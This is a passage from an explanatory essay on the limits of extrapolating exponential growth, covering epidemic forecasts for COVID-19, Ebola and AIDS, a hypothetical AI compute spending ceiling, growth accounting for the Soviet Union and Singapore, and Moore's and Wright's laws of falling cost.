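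Sanche and colleagues attribute the estimates of slower growth to sparse data. Li and colleagues used cases from before 4 January, when there were few patients, some may have caught the virus from animals, and doctors were not yet looking for it widely. The estimates from travellers abroad were based on a handful of people.

Across 11 early studies of COVID-19, *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* found mean doubling times from 2.3 to 7.4 days. In four weeks, 1,000 infections would grow to about 14,000 at the slow end and more than four million at the fast end. Later data favour the fast end. *Super-spreading events initiated the exponential growth phase of COVID-19* put the doubling time at 1.9 to 3 days in China, six European countries and New York State, counting from when each outbreak was large enough to measure.

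Knowing the mechanism did not give anyone a precise growth rate, but it did support one conclusion despite the disagreement. Li and colleagues thought the reproduction number might be as low as 1.4, and Sanche and colleagues thought it might be as high as 8.9. At any value in that range, the virus would keep spreading through a population with no immunity until people changed their behaviour or ran out of others to infect. The size of the response needed was much less certain. Transmission stops growing once a share 1 − 1/*R*₀ of the population is immune, which is 55 per cent for a reproduction number of 2.2 and 82 per cent for Sanche and colleagues' central estimate of 5.7.

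They also projected how many people in Wuhan would have been infected by the end of January without any control measures. Their central figure was 233,400, with a range of 39,000 to 778,000, a twentyfold spread for a date only eight days after the lockdown. Nobody can check the projection, because it assumed no control measures and the city was locked down. By 9 February the doubling time had lengthened across mainland China's provinces, according to *Doubling Time of the COVID-19 Epidemic by Province, China*.

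### The Ebola projection of 2014

A better-known projection came from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in September 2014, when Ebola was spreading through Liberia and Sierra Leone. Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, built a more detailed version of the SIR model. They divided patients into those in treatment units, those isolated reasonably well at home, and those at home without isolation, and gave each group its own daily risk of infecting others. The last group's risk included infections from unsafe burials.

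Reported cases in the two countries together were doubling about every 20 days. The model projected 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015 if this growth continued, with no further interventions and no change in behaviour. The team compared the number of hospital beds in use with the number the model implied, and estimated that there were 2.5 times as many cases as reported. This correction raised the projection to 1.4 million.

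The whole epidemic, including Guinea, ended with about 28,600 reported cases. The comparable projection, 550,000, also excluded unreported cases and was about nineteen times too high. The same model had done well over two weeks. It projected 2,618 cases in Liberia by 9 September, against 2,407 reported, and 1,505 in Sierra Leone by 13 September, against 1,620 reported.

According to *Evaluating Subcriticality during the Ebola Epidemic in West Africa*, Liberia's confirmed cases peaked at 364 in the first week of September, nearly three weeks before the CDC published its projection on the 26th. Foreign governments were then still announcing the extra treatment beds they would provide, so those beds can't have caused the peak, although they may have sped up the decline. *Evidence for Declining Numbers of Ebola Cases* (Nyenswah, Westercamp and colleagues, November 2014) examined the decline in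 the county around Monrovia, which had about half of Liberia's cases. By then West Africa had recorded about 13,200 cases in all.

A small drop in transmission was enough to stop the epidemic growing. *Understanding Ebola* cites United Nations figures that put the reproduction number at about 1.4 in September 2014 and below 1.0 in December. At 1.4, transmission has to fall by less than a third for the epidemic to start shrinking. Meltzer and colleagues had listed a "spontaneous change" in burials or in contact with the sick among the things that could break the trend. They suggested that projections of about three months might be more appropriate, though their own ran nearly five months beyond their data.

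Other modellers also misjudged where the epidemic would turn. *Estimating the Reproduction Number of Ebola Virus (EBOV) During the 2014 Outbreak* (Althaus, 2014) found that the reproduction number might have fallen to about one in Sierra Leone by the end of July, but had not declined in Liberia by the end of August. Liberia's confirmed cases peaked within days of that date, while Sierra Leone's kept rising until late November. *Modeling the Impact of Interventions on an Epidemic of Ebola* forecast no peak before the end of 2014 and concluded that better contact tracing and infection control would not be enough to halt the epidemic.

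The CDC's figure of 1.4 million was wrong as a prediction, but it was only half of a conditional forecast. The other half, which people quote less often, was that the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January if about 70 per cent of patients were in treatment units or reasonably well isolated by late December. In a scenario where the share in treatment units rose gradually to 70 per cent, each month's delay in starting roughly tripled peak daily cases. An official deciding how many beds to send needed those comparisons more than an accurate total.

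### Bell curves for AIDS and Covid

Some forecasters have tried to predict epidemics from the shape of the curve alone. In 1840 the English statistician William Farr proposed that epidemics rise and fall in a roughly symmetrical bell shape. In 1990 Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir, who had founded the CDC's Epidemic Intelligence Service, applied Farr's law to AIDS in the United States.

Annual cases had risen from 920 in 1982 to 19,333 in 1987, but the growth was slowing, and a bell curve fitted the six years closely. The curve projected 21,978 cases for 1988, 21,604 for 1989 and 18,363 for 1990. The ratios of each year's cases to the previous year's are 1.137, 0.983 and 0.850, and each ratio is 0.865 times the one before. If the ratios kept shrinking at that rate, the epidemic would fade away by the mid-1990s, after about 200,000 cases.

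Doctors reported more than 40,000 cases in 1990, over twice the forecast, and by the end of 2000 the American total had passed 700,000. A broader definition of AIDS, which the CDC adopted in 1993, explains only some of the difference. The constant 0.865 summarized six years of reports and contained no information about how HIV spreads. Without treatment, the virus takes about ten years on average to cause AIDS, so most of the people who would fall ill in the 1990s were already infected when Bregman and Langmuir drew their curve.

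Forecasters who used the mechanism could take account of those people. *Chronicle of an Epidemic Foretold* describes the method, which estimates AIDS cases in year *t* as

*A*(*t*) = ∫ *I*(*x*) *H*(*t* − *x*) d*x*,

where *H* is the estimated level of HIV infection in an earlier year and *I*(*x*) is the chance that the disease takes *x* years to appear. (This *I* is not the *I* of the SIR model.) The CDC's first projections by this method were too high. They came down towards the reported numbers over four editions as researchers learned more about infections and incubation. A wrong mechanism-based forecast can be repaired by measuring its inputs better. The bell curve had no inputs to measure, and its users could only wait for more cases and fit it again.

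A similar curve influenced American policy in the spring of 2020. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, forecast Covid deaths so that hospitals could plan for beds and ventilators. Early versions of its model assumed a symmetrical rise and fall. Under that assumption, an epidemic two weeks from its peak would be back to its present level in four weeks and falling fast, as Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020) point out in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*. In early April IHME projected about 60,000 American deaths by early August, but more than 150,000 people had died by then.

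The curve had some justification, since hospitals needed figures within days and nobody had yet measured the virus well enough to be confident of a more elaborate model. But its symmetrical decline was an assumption, and a reassuring one when most Americans were still susceptible. A research group at Imperial College London, using a conventional contagion model, had warned that cases could surge again once governments lifted restrictions. In 17 states with enough deaths to analyse, Weitz and colleagues found examples of long plateaus and slow declines, and in many places a resurgence followed. IHME soon switched to a contagion model.

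### What the weekly Covid forecasts got right

From April 2020, the US Covid-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts from dozens of teams every week and archived them so that researchers could score them later. Teams had to give ranges as well as single figures. A 95 per cent range should contain the eventual number 95 times in 100. The main score rewards narrow ranges and penalizes those that miss the eventual number.

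*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models that forecast deaths between April 2020 and October 2021, and compared each with a baseline forecast that next week's deaths would equal last week's. Eighteen models beat the baseline. The best was the ensemble, which combined all the eligible forecasts and had 39 per cent less error than the baseline. IHME's contagion model had 21 per cent less error, but its 95 per cent ranges were too narrow and contained the actual number of deaths only 59 per cent of the time.

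The leading models included some built on contagion and others that mostly projected the recent curve, so modelling the mechanism gave no clear advantage in forecasts of one to four weeks. A contagion model that holds transmission constant also projects recent growth forward, and only seven of the 28 models explicitly assumed that social distancing or other behaviour would change during the forecast.

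Errors grew quickly with the length of the forecast. Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76 per cent more error than forecasts one week ahead. For the two teams that regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead, the error at that range was about three to four times as large as at one week. The forecasts also tended to be too high while deaths were falling and too low while they were rising, so the usual mistake during a surge was to expect too little growth.

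Cases were harder to forecast than deaths. People who die of Covid have usually tested positive weeks earlier, so forecasters can already see many of the infections that will lead to deaths, but to forecast cases they have to anticipate infections that have not happened yet. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, found that only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline at state level. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the 95 per cent ranges contained the reported number. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In its last set, made as the more contagious Omicron variant was spreading, the ensemble missed in most places even one week ahead.

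### Why turning points are hard to forecast

Better data would have helped with only some of this. In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) added a lockdown to the SIR model. Susceptible people enter confinement at a rate *q* and leave it, or break its rules, at a rate *p*. In the long run a share *p*/(*p* + *q*) of them are still circulating, and the reproduction number settles at *R*₀*p*/(*p* + *q*). If that number is below one, the epidemic shrinks. If it is above one, the epidemic slows for a while and then resumes exponential growth at a lower rate, until it runs out of people to infect.

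In the example with a reproduction number of 2.5, suppose 38 per cent of susceptible people keep circulating in one city during lockdown and 42 per cent in another. The reproduction number settles at 0.95 in the first city and 1.05 in the second. Over the next three months, the number infected falls by nearly 60 per cent in the first city and grows to about two and a half times its starting level in the second, which then has six times as many infected people as the first. Yet both curves bend in nearly the same way when the lockdown takes hold, and nobody could distinguish 38 per cent from 42 per cent in the early data.

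Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spain's records for March 2020. Schools had closed on the 11th and a strict lockdown had begun on the 14th. The curve was bending by the 29th, but the fit gave only a 26 per cent chance that the lockdown would bring the epidemic under control. Cases peaked around 18 April. The 26 per cent could still have been right, because events with a one-in-four chance often happen, and because the forecast covered only the first lockdown, while the government also closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March. Even after the peak, the data drifted away from the most likely forecast within about two weeks, and the end date of the outbreak was still uncertain by about three months.

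To check whether bad records were to blame, the researchers used the model's own equations to generate perfect data for an epidemic that the lockdown had failed to control. When they fitted the model to the growth phase, it still produced a wide range of possible futures, and the lockdown succeeded in 3 per cent of them. The perfect data therefore left little doubt that this epidemic would keep growing, but did not determine how large it would become. If the epidemic had been closer to the threshold between growth and decline, the data would not have determined whether it would keep growing either.

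Chance also limits forecasts of small outbreaks, because one infected person may meet nobody and another may go to a wedding. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* considered outbreaks that were bound to die out, with perfectly known rates of infection and recovery. Unless people recovered at least about 2.4 times as fast as they infected others, the typical variation in an outbreak's final size was larger than the average size.

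### Behaviour and the reproduction number

Infected people are not the only ones who affect the growth of an epidemic. When deaths rise, people stay at home, and when deaths fall, they go out again. Weitz and colleagues put this into a contagion model by dividing the transmission rate β by

1 + (δ/δ<sub>c</sub>)^*k*,

where δ is the current death rate, δ<sub>c</sub> is the death rate at which people's caution cuts transmission in half, and *k* is how sharply they respond.

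Suppose a region of ten million people has an initial reproduction number of 3, and transmission halves when 50 people a day are dying. If *k* is 1, 100 deaths a day cut transmission to a third, which brings the reproduction number down to 1. People become more careful if deaths rise above that level, so the epidemic shrinks, and they relax if deaths fall below it, so the epidemic grows. If one infection in a hundred is fatal, 100 deaths a day mean 10,000 infections a day. At that rate it would take nearly two years to infect two-thirds of the population, the point at which immunity alone would stop the growth. The epidemic therefore levels off early, with most people still susceptible, and stays on a plateau.

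In practice, people respond to deaths that result from infections weeks earlier. When Weitz and colleagues added a delay of one to four weeks between infection and death, the plateau turned into waves, and longer delays produced larger waves.

The pattern was widespread in 2020. The economists Andrew Atkeson, Karen Kopecky and Tao Zha compared countries and American states after each had recorded its first 25 Covid-19 deaths. Daily deaths grew at very different rates at first, but within about a month the growth rate had fallen close to zero nearly everywhere, and the implied reproduction number then stayed around one. Because this happened under very different government policies, they doubted that official restrictions explained most of the slowdown. Voluntary caution is a natural explanation, but their comparison could not separate it from other causes the places shared.

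The simple version of the behavioural model, in which people respond only to deaths, also wrongly predicts that they will go on reducing their movements until deaths peak. Weitz and colleagues compared deaths with Google's mobility data and found that in most of the 17 states people had begun to move around more before the peak. They could reproduce this by adding fatigue, which leads people to go out again, and lasting precautions such as masks, which make each contact safer. That explanation is plausible, but they devised it after seeing the data.

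In *Conflating Convenience with Correctness*, the economist Amar Bhidé objects to the exponential curves that filled his email and Facebook feed during the pandemic. He blames "epidemiological hubris", the belief that the equation for infections is known and that neither it nor its parameters, including *R*₀, change. Anyone could fit an exponential to the first recorded infections, he writes, just as they could to the number of "eyeballs" that websites attracted before the internet bubble burst in 2000. He expects such growth to tail off, for reasons that vary from case to case.

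He is right that people change the reproduction number, and the Ebola projection shows how wrong a forecast can be when it holds that number fixed. But epidemiologists did not generally believe it was fixed. They distinguish *R*₀, which describes a population with no immunity and its usual habits, from the effective reproduction number, which changes as people become immune or more careful. Meltzer and colleagues named changes in behaviour as a reason to distrust their own long projection. The comparison with the internet bubble also leaves out a difference in the evidence. In early 2020 researchers could trace who had infected whom, which gave them a reason besides the curve to expect the next few doublings.

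### How far ahead an epidemic exponential reaches

A forecaster can extrapolate an epidemic for about as long as people's habits and the virus are likely to stay the same, usually a few weeks. How much the epidemic grows in that time depends on how fast cases double. Ebola cases doubled every 20 days, so two weeks was less than one doubling, while Covid cases doubled every three days and so went through seven doublings in three weeks. The early warnings about Covid therefore needed only a short extrapolation. Hospitals could be in trouble before the growth rate was likely to change, and most of the patients they would see in the following week or two had already caught the virus.

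Beyond that, the mechanism supports conditional forecasts. In the first example, 89 per cent of the city catches the disease if nobody changes their behaviour, and the disease dwindles if people cut their contacts by 70 per cent. Both forecasts can be true, and officials can compare them to see what is at stake. To estimate how likely people are to cut their contacts, a forecaster needs evidence about how people respond to danger, which infection counts alone cannot supply.

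## How rising spending produces exponential growth

The second saver's balance grew exponentially because the deposits rose every year and each dollar added a dollar to the balance. Most spending does not produce results so steadily, so growth also depends on how much each extra dollar adds.

### Power laws and logarithms

Suppose a company's sales are proportional to the square root of its advertising budget, so it must quadruple the budget to double its sales. It spends $1 million in the first year and sells 1,000 units. If it spends $4 million, $16 million and $64 million over the next three years, it sells 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000. A chart of these sales looks like the early spread of a virus, although no customer has persuaded anyone else to buy. The chart doesn't show that the first doubling took an extra $3 million a year and the third an extra $48 million. If the company then holds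 its budget at $64 million, sales stay at 8,000 a year.

This is an example of a power law, in which an output *Y* depends on an input *X* as

*Y* = *AX*^α,

where *A* and α are constants. In the example α is 0.5. If the input grows exponentially at rate *g*, then *X* = *X*₀*e*^(*gt*), and

*Y* = *AX*₀^α *e*^(α*gt*).

The output therefore grows exponentially too, at rate α*g*. When α is below one, returns are diminishing and the output grows more slowly than the input, but its growth is still exponential.

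Returns can also be logarithmic, so that *Y* = *a* + *b* ln *X*. The same exponential input then gives

*Y* = *a* + *b* ln *X*₀ + *bgt*,

which is a straight line. With returns like these, the company's fourfold increases in budget would each add the same number of sales, taking it from 1,000 to 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000.

The unit of measurement can determine which case applies. In the formula from Ho and colleagues, an AI's time horizon is an exponential function of its capability score. If the score rises with the logarithm of compute, the time horizon follows a power law in compute, and exponential growth in compute would produce both the straight line on the index and the doublings in time horizon. In both cases, progress slows in proportion to the input's growth rate. If *g* falls to a quarter of its old value, the growth rate of the time horizon and the slope of the index also fall to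 a quarter of theirs.

### A spending ceiling

A hypothetical AI industry spends $1 billion a year on compute and triples its spending every year. To reach 1 per cent of a $111 trillion world economy, or $1.11 trillion, its spending would have to grow 1,110-fold. That would take (ln 1,110)/(ln 3), or about 6.4 years.

Suppose also that hardware improves so that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year. Compute then grows by a factor of 3 × 1.4, or 4.2, a year. If investors will not spend more than one per cent of the economy, then once spending reaches that limit, it can grow only as fast as the economy. If the economy grows by, say, 3.5 per cent a year, compute grows by a factor of about 1.45 a year. The table gives the yearly growth factors, with the logarithmic growth rate *r* in brackets.

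| | Before the ceiling | At the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3 (1.10) | 1.035 (0.03) |
| Calculation per dollar | 1.4 (0.34) | 1.4 (0.34) |
| Compute | 4.2 (1.44) | 1.45 (0.37) |

Compute grows at about a quarter of its former rate, doubling every 22 months instead of about every six. If a time horizon had been doubling every seven months and depended only on compute, through a power law, it would now double every 27 months. Its growth would still be exponential, but extrapolating the old rate for five more years would predict about nine doublings, when there would be only slightly more than two.

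The one per cent ceiling is arbitrary, but the date does not depend much on it. If investors were willing to fund spending up to 10 per cent, spending would reach the ceiling only 2.1 years later, because it triples every year. The growth rate of spending matters more. If spending doubled each year instead of tripling, it would take ten years to reach one per cent.

The growth rate of compute in this example stays constant until the year spending reaches its limit, whereas the growth rate in the SIR model declines a little with every infection. A forecaster therefore couldn't predict the slowdown from the curve alone and would have to compare the spending with the size of the economy.

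### Growth accounting

The logarithmic rates in the table add up, so they show how much each cause contributes. Before the ceiling, spending accounts for 1.10 of the 1.44, or about 77 per cent of the growth in compute, and better hardware for the rest. Economists do the same for whole countries and call it growth accounting. They split the growth of output, *g*<sub>Y</sub>, into

*g*<sub>Y</sub> = *g*<sub>A</sub> + *sg*<sub>K</sub> + (1 − *s*)*g*<sub>L</sub>.

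Here *g*<sub>K</sub> is the growth of capital (machines, buildings and roads), *g*<sub>L</sub> is the growth of labour, and *s* is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. *g*<sub>A</sub> is the growth of total factor productivity, or output per unit of input. Economists can't observe *g*<sub>A</sub> directly, so they calculate it by subtracting the contributions of capital and labour from the growth of output. Any mistake in measuring the inputs therefore makes *g*<sub>A</sub> wrong too.

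The economist Paul Krugman, in *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (1994), uses ditch-digging to illustrate the difference between adding capital and becoming more efficient. A man with a bulldozer digs faster than a man with a shovel only because he has more capital to work with. A country can grow for a while by buying bulldozers, but each one adds less than the one before.

In Krugman's example, each worker begins with $10,000 of equipment and produces $10,000 a year. New equipment earns 40 per cent, and the country invests 20 per cent of its output. In the first year it adds $2,000 of equipment per worker, which raises output by $800, or 8 per cent. When equipment has doubled to $20,000, output is at most $14,000. Investing 20 per cent of that buys $2,800 of equipment, but the return has fallen to perhaps 30 per cent, so output rises by $840, or 6 per cent. If the return falls to 25 per cent,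 growth slows to 5 per cent.

The country could get back to 8 per cent growth by investing more. It would need another $1,120 of output per worker, which takes about $3,700 of investment per worker at a 30 per cent return, or $4,480 at 25 per cent. Its investment share would have to rise from 20 per cent to 27 per cent in the first case or 32 per cent in the second, and keep rising as returns fell further.

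If the investment share stops rising and stays fixed, capital eventually grows at the same rate as output, because capital comes from investment. Setting *g*<sub>K</sub> equal to *g*<sub>Y</sub> in the formula, with no productivity growth, gives *g*<sub>Y</sub> = *g*<sub>L</sub>. The economy then grows no faster than its workforce, however high the investment share is.

### The Soviet Union

In the 1961 edition of the best-known American economics textbook, Paul Samuelson estimated that Soviet output was about half of American output and growing faster. According to Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010), he projected that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one as early as 1984 or as late as 1997. To catch up from half, Soviet output would have had to grow about three percentage points a year faster than American output for the early date, or about two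 for the late one. By the 1980 edition, the dates had moved to 2002 and 2012.

Levy and Peart (2011), in *Soviet growth and American textbooks*, found the same pattern in other textbooks between 1960 and 1980. In these books, the Soviet economy was growing faster than the American one, yet the ratio of Soviet to American output stayed the same from edition to edition. These claims were inconsistent, because growing two percentage points a year faster would have raised the ratio from a half to about three quarters over those twenty years.

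Samuelson's textbook supported its extrapolation with a mechanism, that the Soviet Union would grow faster because it invested a larger share of its output. Levy and Peart trace the error partly to the further assumption that the Soviet economy used its resources efficiently. Bryan Caplan, in Bet On It's *Why Were American Econ Textbooks So Pro-Soviet?*, suspects left-wing sympathies instead. But Lorie Tarshis and Robert Heilbroner, who were further to the left than Samuelson, avoided the mistake in their textbooks. Their books described Soviet institutions in more detail and relied less on a simple model.

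Specialists on the Soviet economy eventually did better. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (2018) recounts that Abram Bergson of Harvard, the most prominent of them, was cautiously optimistic about Soviet growth in 1961 because the state could set the rate of investment. Growth then fell suddenly, from between 6 and 10 per cent a year in the 1950s to less than 2.5 per cent in 1962 and 1963. Bad harvests explained much of the drop, but growth only partly recovered afterwards.

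The CIA first blamed the Soviet slowdown on military spending, which a government can reverse. By 1970 its analysts had given up that explanation, because defence had taken a larger share of output in the 1950s, when growth was fast. Bergson had meanwhile argued that because the Soviet workforce was growing slowly, capital had to grow faster than output to keep growth up, so the state would have to invest an ever larger share of national income. That left less for consumers, and a growing part of the investment went on replacing worn-out equipment. The investment share did rise, from about 23 per cent in the late 1950s to about 27 per cent in 1969, but growth still slowed. A 1967 CIA study estimated that productivity growth fell from 2.8 per cent a year in the late 1950s to 0.6 per cent in the early 1960s.

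Bergson and the CIA changed their minds about Soviet growth only after it had dropped, but early enough to foresee that the problem would get worse. Krugman is therefore too generous when he writes that growth accounting predicted the slowdown long before it became obvious. *Rise and decline of the Soviet economy* puts growth at over 5 per cent a year from 1928 to 1970, then 3.7 per cent in the early 1970s, 2.6 per cent in the late 1970s and 2.0 per cent in the early 1980s.

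Economists still disagree about why the returns to Soviet investment fell. Saul (2017), in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*, sets out the two main explanations. One is that productivity growth fell because central planning was rigid and the state rescued enterprises that lost money. The other is that machines were a poor substitute for workers. If every bulldozer needs a driver and every driver already has one, another bulldozer adds nothing. In terms of the power law, α shrinks as the input grows, and exponential spending no longer produces exponential output.

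Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, favoured the explanation about machines and workers. They found that the slowdown from 1950 to 1987 was consistent with steady productivity growth and falling returns to capital. They also found that the Soviet Union had relied on accumulating capital no more than Japan or South Korea had, so heavy investment alone does not explain the failure. Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found a statistical error in their work that substantially changed the results. Easterly and Fischer (2008), in *Reply to Brendan Beare*, accepted the correction but maintained that a modified model still supported their explanation.

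Under either explanation, a forecaster can't predict growth from inputs alone. The Soviet state continued to invest more than a quarter of output into the 1980s, but growth slowed because each rouble invested added less to output.

### Singapore and its neighbours

Singapore is the purest case of growth by inputs, at least on the figures in *The Tyranny of Numbers* (Young, 1994). Between 1966 and 1990 its output grew by 8.5 per cent a year. Capital grew by 11.5 per cent a year and received 53 per cent of national income, so it contributed 6.1 percentage points of growth. Labour, adjusted for education and hours, grew by 5.7 per cent a year and received 47 per cent, so it contributed 2.7 points. Together the inputs account for 8.8 points, slightly more than the actual growth, which implies that productivity fell by 0.3 per cent a year.

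Krugman used these findings to argue that Asia's boom would slow as the Soviet one had. Singapore had raised the employed share of its population from 27 to 51 per cent and the investment share of output from 11 to more than 40 per cent. In 1966 more than half its workers had no formal education, and by 1990 two-thirds had finished secondary school. A country can make such changes only once. Krugman concluded that forecasts of Asian supremacy might look almost as silly by 2010 as the old forecasts of Soviet supremacy.

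The other economies fit this account less well. Young found productivity growth of 2.3 per cent a year in Hong Kong and, excluding agriculture, 2.4 per cent in Taiwan and 1.6 per cent in South Korea. He called these rates ordinary by international standards, a milder conclusion than Krugman's "startlingly little evidence of improvements in efficiency". According to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Asia's growth elixir*, productivity then became the largest source of growth in South Korea and Taiwan between 1990 and 2010.

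Singapore's economy also kept growing, by more than 5 per cent a year on average from 1994 to 2010. This was slower than before but much faster than growth in the United States. Singapore's income per person is now higher than America's.

Some economists also doubt that Singapore's productivity ever stagnated. Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, measured productivity from wages and the return on capital instead of from quantities of labour and machinery. The two methods should agree, because when output per unit of input rises, wages or the return on capital must rise too. If Singapore had accumulated capital without becoming more productive, the return on that capital should have fallen steeply. Hsieh found that it had stayed constant, and his estimate of productivity growth was therefore more than two percentage points a year higher than earlier ones.

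Young had already disputed an earlier version of these estimates in *Alternative Estimates of Productivity Growth in the NICs*, which attributes most of the gap to errors of calculation and method. Fernald and Neiman (2011) explain the gap differently. Singapore's government gave some firms cheap loans and low taxes, and Hsieh's figures for the cost of capital covered only the firms that did not get them. Monopoly profits were also shrinking, which lowered the return on capital in the national accounts but not in Hsieh's data. After allowing for both, Fernald and Neiman conclude that technology in Singapore as a whole got slightly worse, close to what Young had found. In the favoured firms, output grew by nearly 10 per cent a year for two decades while technology declined.

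The argument continues. Bakker (2023) contends that the standard method gives capital too much weight because it counts some rent on urban land as income from capital. If land rent made up 13 of capital's 53 percentage points in Young's figures, and the amount of land did not grow, productivity growth would rise from −0.3 per cent a year to 1.2 per cent. An estimate that changes sign so easily is weak evidence that Singapore learned nothing. The evidence that inputs rose enormously is much stronger, since it comes from counting workers, diplomas and buildings.

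### How long rising inputs can last

Growth that depends on rising inputs can continue for decades and transform a country. Even at 5 per cent a year, Soviet output grew nearly eightfold between 1928 and 1970, and Singapore's grew by about the same factor between 1966 and 1990. Someone who correctly attributed either boom to rising spending at the start, and dismissed it for that reason, would have badly underestimated the next twenty years of growth.

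When growth comes from rising inputs, we can estimate when it must slow by looking at how much further those inputs can rise. The share of Singapore's population in work grew by about 2.6 per cent a year. At that rate, everyone in the country, including infants, would have had a job by about 2015. We can tell without an economic model that this source of growth would run out well before then.

The share of output that a country invests has no such obvious limit. Krugman thought 40 per cent amazingly high and 70 per cent ridiculous, which leaves a wide range where the limit could lie. He also expected China's growth to slow from 10 per cent a year to a "more realistic" 7 per cent. By official figures, China kept growing at close to 10 per cent until 2010, while investment rose to more than 45 per cent of its output. Krugman's reasoning about inputs was sound, but China had more room to increase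 them than he assumed, and its productivity was also improving.

Misjudging the limit shifts the date of a slowdown less when the input is rising fast. China could take years to raise its investment share by a few points, so a small error about the limit could shift the date substantially. In the hypothetical AI industry, a tenfold error shifted the date of the slowdown by only about two years.

### Outside money and reinvested returns

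So far the spending has come from a budget that somebody decides to increase. But the money can also come from what earlier spending produced, and then the growth does feed itself. The Soviet Union put much of its industrial output into building new factories, and Singapore paid for most of its investment from domestic savings, so some of the growth in both economies fed itself. Their governments also raised the share of output that was invested, and the growth that came from raising that share could not continue indefinitely.

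Suppose a company owns equipment worth *K*. Each dollar of equipment earns *v* dollars a year after running costs, the company reinvests all of it, and a fraction δ of the equipment wears out each year. Then

d*K*/d*t* = (*v* − δ)*K*.

This is the equation for the early stage of an epidemic, with *v* in place of the infection rate β and δ in place of the recovery rate γ. If a dollar of equipment earns 50 cents a year and 20 per cent wears out, the stock of equipment grows at a rate of 0.3 a year and doubles every 2.3 years. A dollar's worth lasts five years on average and pays for $2.50 of new equipment in that time, so its reproduction number is 2.5. The company can keep growing this way without new investors, but only if returns hold up. If *v* fell to 20 cents, it could only replace what wore out. In Krugman's example, returns fall as equipment accumulates, and growth slows even though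 the country keeps reinvesting the same share.

Now suppose that each dollar of equipment earns only 10 cents a year. Over its life it earns enough to buy 50 cents of new equipment, so its reproduction number is 0.5. The company can still double its equipment every year if investors put in enough money the first year and double the amount each year after that, but its equipment will shrink if they stop. Similarly, in a country where each case causes, on average, only half a new one, case numbers can still double every week if the number of infected travellers arriving doubles every week, but the outbreak will die out if the arrivals stop.

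Whether money comes from outside depends on what earned it. A company that pays for data centres with advertising profits is funding them from outside, because the data centres did not earn that money, even though the company did. Loans also count as outside money until the equipment earns enough to repay them.

Outside investors usually fund a business because they expect returns later. If they are right, the reproduction number rises above one and the business can grow without their money. Until then, growth depends on their confidence, which can end long before spending reaches any limit set by the size of the economy. A forecaster could judge how far AI's growth has made this transition by comparing what AI equipment earns, after running costs, with what companies spend on more of it.

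## Moore's law, solar panels and the problem of separating time from effort

The hypothetical AI industry kept getting 1.4 times as much calculation per dollar each year as the year before, even after its spending reached the ceiling. That assumes hardware improves at a steady rate whatever companies spend on it. If hardware improves because companies make and buy so much of it, a slowdown in spending would slow the improvement too, and compute would grow more slowly than the 1.45 times a year in the example.

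### Two laws of falling cost

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. Researchers now also use the name "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by a constant factor each year:

*c* = *c*₀*e*^(−*mt*).

Here *c* is the cost of one unit after *t* years and *m* is the rate of decline, and the formula has no term for effort.

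The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright had proposed a different rule in 1936. He found that the cost of an aeroplane fell as a power of the number already built:

*c* = *Bx*^(−*w*),

where *x* is cumulative production, and *B* and *w* are constants. For aircraft, *w* is often about 0.32, which means that each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20 per cent. The usual explanation is that workers and managers learn by doing. Under Wright's law, the cost stops falling if the factory closes, however many years go by.

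In 1979 Devendra Sahal showed why the two laws are hard to tell apart. If cumulative production grows exponentially, so that *x* = *x*₀*e*^(*gt*), Wright's law becomes

*c* = *Bx*₀^(−*w*) *e*^(−*wgt*).

This is Moore's law with *m* equal to *wg*.

Suppose cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent. The cost then falls by about 7 per cent a year, and both laws fit the record perfectly. Now suppose annual production stops growing. Under Moore's law, the cost still falls by 20 per cent every three years. Under Wright's law, the next 20 per cent fall takes 4.3 years and the one after that takes 8.7, because each doubling requires the factories to make as many units as they have made in their whole history. After 13 years of flat production, a unit that cost $100 at the start would cost $38 under Moore's law and $64 under Wright's.

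### Why past data rarely separate them

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared the laws on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. They fitted each law to the data before some past date, used it to forecast later costs and measured the errors. Wright's law was the most accurate, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

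Sahal's result explains the near tie. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and dividing each technology's *m* by its *g* gave nearly the same *w* as fitting Wright's law directly. Nagy and colleagues also tried a law that combined time and experience. It fitted the past well but forecast badly, because the effects of time and experience were hard to separate in the data. In a later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Wright's law was again only slightly better than Moore's, and the two usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts.

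Even a close fit to Wright's law does not prove that production lowers costs, because lower prices also increase sales. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, explain the problem with a model from the economist William Nordhaus. If cost falls at a rate *f* and production grows at a rate *q*, then

*f* = *a* + *bq* and *q* = *d* + ε*f*.

Here *a* is how fast cost would fall if experience did not grow, *b* is the true effect of experience, *d* is how fast demand would grow at a constant price, and ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. A researcher who plots cost against cumulative production measures *f*/*q*, which equals (*a* + *bd*)/(*d* + *a*ε), and may mistake it for *b*.

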